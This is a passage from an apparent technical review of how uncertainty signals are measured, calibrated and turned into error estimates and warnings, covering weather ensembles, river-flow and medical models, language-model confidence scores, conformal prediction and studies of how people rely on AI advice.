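A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is underdispersive, with members too close together for the errors it makes, and a ratio above 1 means they are too far apart. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) gives the spread as √((M − 1)/(M + 1)) times the error. The two versions of the factor agree if one version divides by M when calculating the ensemble variance and the other divides by M − 1. Mixing them up would misstate the expected error of a ten-member ensemble by about 5%.

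A low ratio can mean that the members are too similar, but *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) mentions two other causes, errors in the observations and a constant bias in the forecasts. If the ten-member ensemble above were also 1 °C too warm every day, its typical error would rise from 2.1 °C to 2.3 °C, but its spread would still be 2 °C.

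### What recent checks of AI ensembles found

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared 50 members of each with wind speeds measured at 9,246 stations between September and November 2025. They used a rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls into each of the 51 gaps between and beyond the sorted members. If the ensemble is reliable, the observation is equally likely to fall into any gap, so it falls below or above all the members about 4% of the time.

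Both ensembles were strongly underdispersive. The measured wind fell at or beyond the extremes of the forecasts far too often, especially in the first few days, and the physics-based ensemble was consistently somewhat better. Both did worse than a simple forecast made up of the last 50 wind speeds measured at the station, on an overall score that rewards both accuracy and a suitable spread. Statistical corrections fitted to the previous 60 days of forecasts greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

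ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports the opposite fault in the AI ensemble. Its spread is on average larger than its error for a range of variables, including temperature about 1.5 km above sea level between days 2 and 8. The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Wind at a station also depends on nearby hills and buildings, but the ensemble can't represent variation on a scale smaller than its grid, whose points are about 30 km apart. Comparing it with stations therefore tends to make its spread look too small.

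Comparisons on a grid can give much better results. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the lowest and highest gaps of another AI ensemble each contained 3.1 to 5.5% of cases after one day, close to the 4% expected for an ensemble of its size.

The result also depends on whether the spread is checked at single places or for an average over a large area. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) creates four ensembles by adding random changes to the parameters of existing AI weather models. After ten days, their spread-skill ratios were between 0.94 and 1.11 at individual grid points, but the ratio for the spatial average was 3.2 in the ensemble built from GraphCast. This can happen if a member that is too warm in one place tends to be too warm everywhere, because the deviations then don't cancel out in the average. A spread that is about right for a town's temperature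 can therefore be much too large for a whole country's electricity demand.

An average ratio of 1 also doesn't show that the spread tracks changes in error from day to day. An ensemble with a spread of 2 °C every day would have a ratio of 1 if its typical error was 2 °C, but its spread would not distinguish easy days from difficult ones. Forecasters therefore sort the cases by spread, divide them into groups and check whether the error rises with the spread. As with the results for local point density, this works only for groups, because on any single day the ensemble mean can be exactly right by luck, whatever the spread.

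Small ensembles make this check misleading. A variance calculated from M normally distributed members has a random error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}$$

as a share of its true value, or 47% for ten members and 20% for 50. Some days in the high-spread group are there only by chance, so the group's errors are smaller than its spread suggests. If the true variance also differed between days by about 47%, a perfect ten-member ensemble would show a slope of about 0.45 between variance and squared error instead of 1. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examined this effect in ECMWF's forecasts for the coming weeks. In only about 15% of the area did the slope differ significantly from what the limited number of members would produce on its own. A shallow slope is therefore weak evidence against an ensemble unless one has corrected for its size.

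### Beyond the range of the training data

An ensemble whose spread is always too small by the same factor is easy to correct. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) describes an AI ensemble for short-term rain forecasts with a spread of about 0.43 times its error. The ratio was about the same however far ahead the forecast was, so multiplying the spread by 2.3 would make it roughly match the average error.

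River forecasting is one case where the ratio is not constant. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten neural networks to predict daily river flow in 269 areas of western Canada. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Gallant and Wilson trained them on data from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on data from 2013 to 2022.

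The errors were about 2.1 times the spread on ordinary days and 4.3 times the spread on the 10% of days with the highest predicted flow. The spread increased with the flow, but on a logarithmic scale the error rose 1.3 times as fast, so when the spread doubled, the errors became about 2.5 times as large. A single correction factor can't fix this, because one that was right for ordinary days would leave the spread too small during floods.

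The mismatch was largest for flows that the networks had never seen in training:

| Observed flow, compared with 1980–2005 | Error divided by spread | Days in the test (all rivers) |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 10% | 5.7 | 100,974 |
| In the top 1% | 10.4 | 13,295 |
| In the top 0.1% | 14.4 | 2,023 |
| Above the maximum | 17.9 | 603 |

These ratios probably exaggerate the problem a forecaster would face. Selecting days by observed flow picks out many days on which the networks predicted too little, whereas a forecaster can select days only by predicted flow. Gauges are also less accurate during extreme floods. A ratio of 1 would also be an unfair target, because the networks share the same weather data and therefore some of the same errors, which their spread doesn't reflect. The ratio's steady rise is more informative than its level, and it also appeared when Gallant and Wilson grouped the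 days by predicted flow. The most extreme days are also becoming more common, with flows in the former top 0.1% occurring 2.3 times as often in the test years as in the training years.

Despite this, the spread ranked the errors well. Gallant and Wilson removed the days with the largest spread first and tracked the error of those that remained. The ordering was close to perfect, though less so among the days with the highest observed flow. But ranking the days by predicted flow alone worked almost as well, since high flows usually come with large errors. Much of the information in the spread was therefore already in the forecast. A direct test of whether the spread adds information would compare errors on days with similar predicted flow but different spreads.

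### Medical signals that may repeat the prediction

The same doubt applies to medical models. MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, studied models that predict how patients with head and neck cancer will fare after radiotherapy. Two models predicted side effects (a dry mouth and difficulty swallowing), and two predicted survival and control of the tumour after two years. The researchers generated several predictions for each patient in three ways:

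- **Deep ensemble:** ten separately trained networks.
- **Monte Carlo dropout:** 50 runs of one network, each with random parts switched off.
- **Test-time augmentation:** 50 altered versions of the patient's data, for example with the scans rotated or flipped.

Ensembles and dropout generally gave higher uncertainty to wrong predictions. When the researchers excluded the half of patients with the most uncertain predictions, the swallowing model's accuracy rose from about 80% to over 90%. Test-time augmentation, a form of input stability, had mixed results. For the two side-effect models, predictions with a larger variance or mutual information were no less accurate. MacRae and colleagues suspect that alterations suited to scans make little sense for a radiation dose or a patient's age, so seemingly harmless changes to these inputs may not be harmless.

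The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 22% of the patients had difficulty swallowing, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 78% of the time. Excluding patients with uncertain predictions may mostly leave those with a very low predicted risk, for whom "no" is nearly always correct. One of the three uncertainty measures, entropy, is usually calculated from the average prediction. In that case it depends only on how close the predicted risk is to 50%, so it adds nothing to the risk a doctor can already see. The test sets were also small (241 patients for the side effects and 85 for survival and tumour control), and all the patients came from one hospital.

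Another check raised doubts about what the signals measure. Uncertainty due to missing knowledge should shrink as the training data grow. When MacRae and colleagues retrained their models on increasingly large groups of patients, uncertainty shrank only for the ensemble that predicted dry mouth, and only when measured by variance or mutual information. Entropy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

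Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, found an uncertainty signal that changed in the opposite direction to the one expected. They trained three kinds of model to predict which of 7,664 men with prostate cancer would die of it within 13 years. The models were an ensemble of 500 networks, a Bayesian neural network (which learns a distribution for each parameter instead of a single value), and a model with an added Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases. All three performed about equally on the usual measures, with an AUROC of about 0.86 for separating the men who died from the others and an expected calibration error of 0.011.

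The three models gave very different estimates of missing knowledge. The distance-based model's predictions were worse for patients with higher estimates, while the other two models' predictions were better for the patients they gave higher estimates. A doctor who set aside the patients that either of those two models rated most uncertain would have been left with worse predictions.

Blattmann and colleagues think the cause lies in how they measured disagreement. They used the variance of the log-odds, and for a predicted risk p this variance tends to be proportional to

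$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

Near 0 or 1, the log-odds can change a lot without much effect on how well the model fits its training data, so different networks end up with very different values. Converting the log-odds variance to a variance of the probability means multiplying it by about p²(1 − p)², which reverses the order:

| Predicted risk | Variance of the log-odds (relative) | Variance of the probability (relative) |
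|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.01 |

The networks seem to disagree 25 times as much about the patient with a 1% risk as about the patient with a 50% risk on one scale, but only 1/25 as much on the other. Neither difference adds information beyond the predicted risk. This could also partly explain the better results of ensembles in radiotherapy, where MacRae and colleagues measured the variance of the probabilities.

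To separate the possible causes, Blattmann and colleagues created artificial data in which the noise in the labels varied in one direction and the number of training cases in another. The distance-based signal was higher where cases were scarce and hardly changed with the noise, while the other two signals mostly varied with the noise. This is good evidence that the distance-based signal measures missing knowledge. But the researchers ranked all the cancer patients together, so the link with error doesn't prove that the signal adds information beyond the predicted risk. Comparing only patients with the same predicted risk would settle this and also remove the distortion in the table.

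### Hard questions and wrong answers

With language models, a score can rank errors well without taking any account of the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* demonstrates this with a simulation. Each question has its own chance of a correct answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the confidence score is exactly that chance. If the model gives ten answers to a question, all ten get the same score, whether they are right or wrong. The expected calibration error is still close to zero, and AUROC is

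$$\int_0^1 2(1-q)\,(1-q^2)\,dq = \tfrac56 \approx 0.83$$

The first factor is the distribution of scores among wrong answers, and the second is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than q. The score performs well because most wrong answers come from hard questions.

The study therefore adds three measures. The first checks whether the confidence score stays the same when the instructions change but the answer doesn't. The second checks whether answers with the same meaning get similar scores. The third checks whether answers with different meanings get different scores, by comparing the average confidence gap between them with the gap between answers that mean the same thing.

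The researchers applied these measures to ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. Nearly all the methods did well on the first two measures and badly on the last. These are some of the averages for PopQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Source of the confidence score | AUROC | Calibration error | Extra gap between different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the question | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
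| Classifier that also sees the answer | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "true" when the model checks its answer | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The classifier given only the question had the best calibration of these five and a respectable AUROC, but it can't help a user choose between two answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* calls scores that ignore the answer uninformative in practice. That goes too far, because a user deciding which questions to look up can benefit from a good estimate of how hard each one is. This limitation matters more when a system picks the best of several answers.

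The last measure also has a weakness, because it rewards any difference in confidence, even when the wrong answer scores higher. In the simulation, randomly assigning scores of 0 or 1 achieved 0.18 on this measure, more than most of the real methods. The measure works best as a supplement to AUROC. Calculating AUROC separately for the answers to each question would also show whether the correct ones tend to score higher.

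### When the labels are wrong

All the AUROC values above depend on knowing which outputs are correct. This is easy to check for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers need a judge, which is often another language model. *Calibration Is Not Enough* uses GPT-4o to decide whether answers are correct and whether two answers mean the same thing, and acknowledges that this may introduce biases specific to that model.

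Even a few wrong labels can change the result considerably. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose a judge mislabels 5% of them at random. It marks 45 correct outputs as wrong and five wrong outputs as correct, so almost a third of the 140 apparent errors are not errors at all. The "unstable" flag then seems less useful than it is. The opposite happens if the judge shares some of the model's misconceptions and accepts half of the 40 stable errors:

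| Labels | Outputs marked wrong | Unstable outputs among them | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 60 | 0.72 |
| 5% mislabelled at random | 140 | 64 | 0.65 |
| Half of the stable errors accepted | 80 | 60 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the judge marks as correct exactly the errors that the flag misses. This would make stability look like a better sign of correctness than it is, and the mistake would be hard to notice because the model and the judge agree.

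Faulty labels can also make a useless signal look useful. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are long and half are short, and 10% of each are wrong. Length then has an AUROC of 0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the correct long answers, perhaps because they contain details missing from the reference answer, 95 long answers and 50 short ones count as wrong, and the AUROC of length rises to 0.59. Any signal that grows with length would benefit in the same way, such as the improbability of a whole answer, which usually increases with every token. Such a signal could score higher than a better one that doesn't depend on length.

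Random labelling errors affect all signals in a similar way, so they are less likely to change which one ranks highest. Errors related to a signal are more dangerous, and the judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal them. In the table, the judge that accepts half of the stable errors labels 98% of the outputs correctly, while the one that makes random errors labels only 95% correctly. To find errors related to stability, people can label a random sample of the stable outputs and another of the unstable ones, and compare the judge's error rates in the two groups.

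## Turning signals into error estimates and warnings

A flip rate of 0.4 or a dissimilarity index of 0.92 means little to most users, even if the signal tracks error well. They need an expected error, such as "about 11% of answers like this one are wrong", or a flag, a warning that appears when a signal passes a set threshold. Developers need cases with known outcomes to produce either one, so mistakes in the recorded outcomes carry over into the estimates and warnings.

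### Fitting a curve from signal to error

The simplest method uses held-out cases, which the model did not see in training. Developers calculate the signal for each case, check the output against the right answer and average the errors of cases with similar signals. They then fit a monotone curve, in which the expected error never falls as the signal rises. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers from a language model:

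| Flip rate | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Monotone fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 24 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 100 | 9 | 9% | 11% |
| 0.5 or more | 100 | 35 | 35% | 35% |

The drop from 12% to 9% is probably due to chance, so the fit merges those two groups and assigns each the combined error rate of 33/300, or 11%. A user whose answer has a flip rate of 0.4 would then see an expected error of 11%.

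*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes software that estimates the error in environmental maps. It fits a curve relating the dissimilarity index to the cross-validation error, then applies the curve to every pixel to produce a second map of the expected error.

Their example, a map of plant species richness in South America, shows why the held-out cases must include unfamiliar ones. The survey sites form clusters, so random folds again tested the model on easy cases and made it look much more accurate than a stricter test did. A curve fitted to such cases would also have little or no data for the high index values that are likely far from any cluster.

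The stricter test uses folds that imitate the model's real task. An algorithm clusters the sites and merges the clusters into folds in many ways. It keeps the version in which the distances from held-out sites to training sites best match those from the map's pixels to training sites.

A monotone curve can also have the wrong shape. The mistyped blood pressure of 1,300 put the patient very far from the decision boundary. If developers assumed that error always falls with this distance, their curve would estimate almost no chance that the prediction was wrong.

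### Training a second model to predict errors

A curve handles one signal at a time, but developers can train a second model to estimate the chance of error from several signals at once. A simple choice is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted signals to get the log-odds of an error. Suppose it learned this rule from held-out cases:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1-P(\text{wrong})} = -4 + 5 \times \text{flip rate} + 2 \times \text{dissimilarity index}$$

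With a flip rate of 0.4, the chance of error is 17% if the index is 0.2 and 60% if it is 1.2. A curve based on the flip rate alone would give both outputs the same estimate.

More flexible models can learn how signals interact, for example that instability matters most when confidence is high. They can also use signals from inside the main model. Jawad and Caragea mention a method from 2025 that trains extra networks to judge an answer by how stable the main model's internal representations are under small adversarial changes. The method requires access to those representations, which companies usually don't give outsiders.

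An accurate main model makes few mistakes for the second model to learn from. If 2% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 held-out cases contain only about 20 errors, which is too few to learn how four signals interact. The second model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, just like the main one. Including distance among its signals helps only if some of the held-out cases were far from the training data. Updating the main model changes its errors, so developers then have to test the second model again and perhaps retrain it.

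### Folding stability into the confidence score

CaliDist, the method that Jawad and Caragea built on their finding about misleading hints, changes the confidence score itself. It works as follows:

1. The language model classifies the input and gives a confidence score p.
2. The system creates k distractors, at least one for each label that the model did not choose. A distractor can be a false claim ("An expert says the answer is ..."), a question ("Do you think the answer could be ...?") or a misleading sentence inside the input.
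3. The model answers again with each distractor, giving a new confidence score p′ each time.
4. The system calculates two measures of instability and combines them into a reliability score.
5. It converts the reliability score into a correction factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies p by it.

Prediction instability μ is the share of changed answers, weighted by their confidence. Confidence instability δ is the difference between the original confidence and the average confidence with distractors:

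$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } j \text{ changed}]\; p'_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p'_j\Bigr|$$

The reliability score λ and the corrected confidence are

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon}, \qquad p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p}{1+e^{-b(\lambda-a)}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Before the last step, the system rescales λ to lie between 0 and 10. It uses 200 validation cases to set this scale and to choose the values of a and b that give the lowest Brier score.

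Jawad and Caragea illustrate the formulas with three cases that all start at a confidence of 0.9. They set a to 2 and b to 1 and leave out the rescaling:

| Behaviour with distractors | μ | δ | λ | Factor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer, stays confident | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Keeps its answer and its confidence | 0.05 | 0 | very large | 1.00 | 0.90 |
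| Keeps its answer, loses confidence | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Dividing by δ can leave the confidence score unchanged even when every distractor changes the answer. In the first case, the model changed its answer every time, with an average confidence of 0.95. If that average had been 0.91, μ would be 0.91, δ would be 0.01 and λ would be 9, so the corrected score would stay at 0.90. Rescaling and fitting a and b may reduce this problem, but the formula does not rule it out.

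CaliDist greatly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) when the scores came from token probabilities. The ranges below cover the three kinds of distractor, averaged over seven datasets for the first two models and three for the others:

| Model and source of the score | Original ECE | ECE with CaliDist |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, token probability | 0.152 | 0.041–0.045 |
| Qwen3 8B, token probability | 0.263 | 0.038–0.052 |
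| GPT-4o mini, token probability | 0.206 | 0.028–0.041 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, token probability | 0.175 | 0.043–0.051 |
| GPT-4o mini, stated confidence | 0.119 | 0.109–0.122 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated confidence | 0.127 | 0.123–0.130 |

It helped with the confidence that the open models stated in words, but did little or nothing for the stated confidence of GPT-4o mini and Gemini.

Much of the improvement may not come from stability. On one dataset of scientific sentence pairs, Qwen's original ECE and Brier score were both 0.386, as we would expect if Qwen was right 61.4% of the time and nearly always gave a confidence close to 1. Giving every answer a score of 0.614 would reduce the ECE to about zero and the Brier score to 0.237. CaliDist's Brier score was only slightly better, between 0.226 and 0.234. AUROC provides better evidence that stability helps, because a constant score can't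 rank answers. CaliDist raised AUROC from 0.638 to 0.683 on the same dataset, and by 0.08 to 0.10 on three others.

Because the factor is always below 1, CaliDist can lower a score but never raise one that is too low. Merging the signals also hides information from the user. A corrected score of 0.41 could belong to a model that was 90% confident but became unstable when given a hint, or to one that was 41% confident and unaffected by every hint. Looking for misleading text in the prompt might help in the first case but would be pointless in the second. Showing the original score and the two instability measures next to the corrected score would let the user tell these cases apart.

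### A guarantee from past errors

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction guarantees that its estimates will hold for new cases, on average. It uses the errors on past cases to set a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose a weather service has 99 past temperature forecasts that it did not use for training, and it wants ranges that contain the true temperature at least 90% of the time. It sorts the 99 errors by size, ignoring their sign, and finds that the 90th smallest is 3.1 °C. If tomorrow's forecast is 18 °C, the service reports a range of 14.9 to 21.1 °C. In general, with n past cases and an allowed failure rate of α, the margin is

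$$q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{th smallest past error}$$

If tomorrow is like the past days, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the 99 past errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which means it is no larger than 3.1 °C. This holds for any model, but a bad model has larger errors and therefore wider ranges.

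The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If one day in five was stormy, the ranges could contain the true temperature on 96% of calm days and only 66% of stormy ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%. An uncertainty signal can reduce this difference. The service could divide each past error by the ensemble spread for that day and find, for example, that the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8. The margin would then be 1.8 °C on a day with a spread of 1 °C and 5.4 °C on a day with a spread of 3 °C.

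### Flagging losses above a chosen limit

A range of possible temperatures doesn't directly show whether the forecast is safe to use. *Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) applies the conformal idea to the model's loss, a measure of how serious its error is. It trains a second model to predict how likely losses of different sizes are for each input. One version raises the predicted losses for inputs that are far from their neighbours.

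Locus then corrects this second model on a separate set of cases. For each case, it looks up the probability that the second model gave to a loss no larger than the one that occurred. If the second model is accurate, about 90% of these probabilities will be below 0.9. If it tends to underestimate losses, the cutoff that 90% of them fall below may be 0.97. Locus would then use the 97th percentile of the predicted losses, instead of the 90th, as its upper bound.

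With Z for the loss, U for this upper bound and τ for the largest loss the user can accept, Locus flags every output with U above τ. It guarantees that

$$P(Z > \tau \ \text{ and no flag}) \le \alpha$$

An output that isn't flagged has a U of at most τ. If its loss exceeds τ, the loss must also exceed U, which happens in at most a fraction α of all cases.

Barreto and colleagues illustrate this with house prices in King County, using a limit of $70,000 and an α of 10%. For one house, the model predicted $337,830 and the true price was $150,000. The estimated standard deviation of the price was only $17,150, so a warning based on it could have missed this error. Locus gave an upper bound of $188,920 and flagged the prediction. It did not flag another house that an outlier detector marked as unusual, and the model's error for that house was only $2,850.

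They also compared Locus with two other kinds of flag on 13 datasets. They set the limit so that about 30% of losses exceeded it, and each method accepted the 70% of outputs it considered safest. The figures show how many of the accepted outputs still had a loss above the limit, with a range for the four versions of Locus:

| Dataset | Outlier flag | Variance flag | Locus |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 34.8% | 26.6% | 18.8–19.3% |
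| Medical spending | 36.4% | 24.8% | 14.0–15.7% |
| White wine quality | 29.9% | 30.3% | 26.8–28.2% |
| Star | 29.1% | 29.0% | 28.6–29.3% |

Barreto and colleagues describe Locus's rates as substantially lower on every dataset, but on Star, Locus did no better than the other flags or a random choice. The outlier flag did worse than random on house prices and medical spending, where unusual inputs seem to have had fewer large losses. Raising the predicted losses for distant inputs unsurprisingly made little difference on any dataset, since the test and calibration cases came from the same source and few test cases were truly unfamiliar.

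The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because with an α of 10%, up to 10% of all outputs can have a large loss and no flag. If Locus flags 80% of outputs, half of the remaining 20% could have a large loss without violating the guarantee. In the experiments, the rate of large losses among unflagged outputs was close to 10% on nearly all datasets. Barreto and colleagues offer a stricter version that limits this rate directly, but it needs additional labelled cases.

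### Stretching the spread between models

Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, turn model disagreement into a range with a known success rate. Their method first tests several kinds of model and keeps those that predict best. It then trains them on 1,000 bootstrap samples. For each known case, it collects predictions only from the models whose sample left that case out, and finds their median m and their 5th and 95th percentiles. Finally, it stretches all the ranges by a common factor γ until 90% of them contain the known answer:

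$$\bigl[\,m - \gamma\,(m - q_{5}),\;\; m + \gamma\,(q_{95} - m)\,\bigr]$$

If the median prediction for a new case is 20, the percentiles are 18 and 23, and γ is 1.5, the range is 17 to 24.5. Multiplying by γ widens the range more where the models disagree more, whereas adding a constant would widen every range equally.

Agarwal and colleagues tested PCS-UQ and three conformal methods on 17 datasets. All four achieved 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of their ranges contained the right answer. PCS-UQ's ranges were 10 to 20% narrower than those of two of the conformal methods and 5% narrower than those of the third. This is a fairly strong result because the researchers ran each competing method with the kind of model that had done best on the test data.

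PCS-UQ also had more consistent coverage across subgroups, without using information about them during training. But the main comparison averages the subgroups within each dataset, so it could hide poor coverage in one of them. PCS-UQ can combine several kinds of model, but in these experiments it kept only the best one for each dataset. The spread therefore shows how much the predictions depend on the training sample, not how much they vary between kinds of model.

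Training 1,000 copies of a large neural network takes too much computation, so Agarwal and colleagues propose training one network and randomly altering its parameters or switching off parts of it. For image classifiers, these shortcuts were about 30 to 100 times faster than the full method. Their lists of possible labels were about 20% shorter than those from conformal methods, compared with 26% for the full method. The formal proof of coverage applies only to a slightly modified version of PCS-UQ.

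### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, the known cases used to set the margin, bound or stretching factor. More precisely, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, which means that every possible order of them is equally likely. Locus makes the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from the same source.

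This assumption fails when distributional deviation is high, because the calibration cases contain little or no information about the size of the new errors. In the river example, a stretching factor fitted to ordinary days would leave the forecast ranges far too narrow in a record flood.

A coverage guarantee can hold on average even if it fails for every unfamiliar case. Suppose 1% of cases are unfamiliar, and the predicted ranges contain the right answer for 91% of familiar cases but for no unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is then 90%. If the share of unfamiliar cases rises to 20%, coverage drops to 73%.

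Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for such a change. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 version by Tibshirani and colleagues, which gives each calibration case a weight according to how much more common its kind of input has become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

If 10 of 100 calibration days were stormy but half of all new days will be, each stormy day gets a weight of 5 and each calm day a weight of 0.56. The ten stormy days then count as much as the other 90 together. Estimates from the weighted sample are only about as precise as estimates from 36 equally weighted days.

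Weighting requires a good estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed, which is hard to get for images or free text. The relationship between inputs and outcomes must also stay the same. If a new drug lowers the risk of patients with the same symptoms, weighting the earlier patients differently will not account for it.

The calibration cases must also include every kind of input that can occur. If only one of the 100 days were stormy, it would have a weight of 50. A new stormy day would also have a weight of 50, a third of the total. The new day's error is unknown, so the method has to treat it as unlimited, and a 90% range would be infinitely wide. That range is useless as a forecast, but the data can't support a narrower one. If none of the 100 days were stormy, the weights would be undefined.

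Developers can instead check each input's distance from the training data first, for example with the area-of-applicability threshold, and give no error estimate for inputs beyond that threshold. They should then calibrate only on cases that pass the same check.

### How many warnings are right

Even a good flag can be wrong most of the time if errors are rare. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and a flag catches 80% of them but also marks 10% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it marks 160 of the 200 wrong ones and 980 of the 9,800 correct ones:

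$$\frac{160}{160+980} = 14\%$$

Only 14% of the flagged outputs are wrong. The flag is still informative, since 14% is seven times the overall error rate and only 0.45% of the unflagged outputs are wrong. The flag could mark no more than 1.6% of the correct outputs if half of the flagged ones were to be wrong.

Developers can choose a different threshold, but catching more errors usually means more false alarms. The best choice depends on the costs. In this invented example, checking a flagged output costs $5 and always reveals an error if there is one. The last two columns give the total cost of checks and missed errors:

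| Threshold | Errors caught (of 200) | Correct outputs flagged | Flagged outputs that are wrong | Cost at $100 per missed error | Cost at $1,000 per missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 2,450 | 7% | $14,200 | $23,200 |
| Medium | 160 | 980 | 14% | $9,700 | $45,700 |
| High | 100 | 196 | 34% | $11,480 | $101,480 |

The medium threshold is cheapest if a missed error costs $100, but the low threshold is cheapest if a missed error costs $1,000, even though 93% of its warnings are false alarms. With a reliable estimate of each output's chance of error, developers can set the threshold directly from the costs. If a check costs $5 and a missed error costs $100, it pays to check any output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

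Using several flags at once increases false alarms. If three independent flags each mark 10% of correct outputs, and the system shows a warning when any of them does, 27% of correct outputs will carry a warning.

The same arithmetic applies when the model's output is a warning. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, consider a classifier that detects 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of people without pneumonia. They object that a doctor can't tell from these rates whether a particular positive result is right. But a doctor who knows how common pneumonia is among similar patients can use the rates to calculate the probability that it is right. If 5% of those patients have pneumonia, a positive result is right 33% of the time. If half of them have it, a positive result is right 90% of the time.

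Toma and Yusupov also suggest adding tools that warn doctors about patients unlike those in the training data. The reliability of these warnings would also depend on how often the model is wrong, and it can fall as the model improves. If the error rate in the first example dropped from 2% to 0.5% and the flag still marked 80% of errors and 10% of correct outputs, only 4% of the flagged outputs would be wrong.

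## What people do when they see these signals

Once developers have turned a signal into an error estimate or a flag, its value depends on how users respond to it. Most experiments on this have shown people some form of confidence score. Far fewer have tested signals such as distance from the training data, and their results are less certain.

### What deployed systems show

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives its users two scores. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that usually folds into a compact shape. The predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT) scores each residue from 0 to 100 for how accurately AlphaFold has placed it relative to its neighbours. The public AlphaFold database colours residues dark blue if they score above 90 and orange if they score below 50. The predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates, for every pair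 of residues, how far one would be from its true position if we lined up the predicted and true structures at the other. It is measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

Many proteins consist of several compact parts, called domains, joined by flexible stretches. If one domain moves relative to another, the distances within each domain stay the same. Both domains can therefore have a pLDDT above 90 even if AlphaFold's prediction of their relative position is unreliable. In the predicted structure of MDC1, a human protein involved in DNA repair, two well-predicted domains lie close together, but the PAE between them is so large that their relative position is essentially arbitrary. A biologist who looked only at the pLDDT colours might plan an experiment around a contact that doesn't exist.

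Both are confidence scores that AlphaFold produces to estimate different kinds of error in its own predictions. A low pLDDT may mean that the residues have no fixed shape in nature or that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict their shape, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

Chat products show much less. The major language-model platforms warn that their systems can make mistakes, but users often accept wrong answers anyway (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*). A warning that is the same for every answer can't help users decide which answers to check.

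Language models also rarely express doubt unprompted. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which piece to place, but each sees only part of it. When the researchers asked the models for a probability for each piece, the models' uncertainty rose as the instructions became vaguer. Yet GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after only 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%.

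### Measuring appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust it and follow its mistakes. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones.

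Agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance, because a person may have reached the same answer independently. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore used a sequential design, in which people answer first and can revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, used this design with 108 people who answered 20 questions each about meals for diabetics. When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 42% of the time (200 of 481 cases). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time (94 of 203). The AI's advice strongly influenced people, but they were no more likely to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong.

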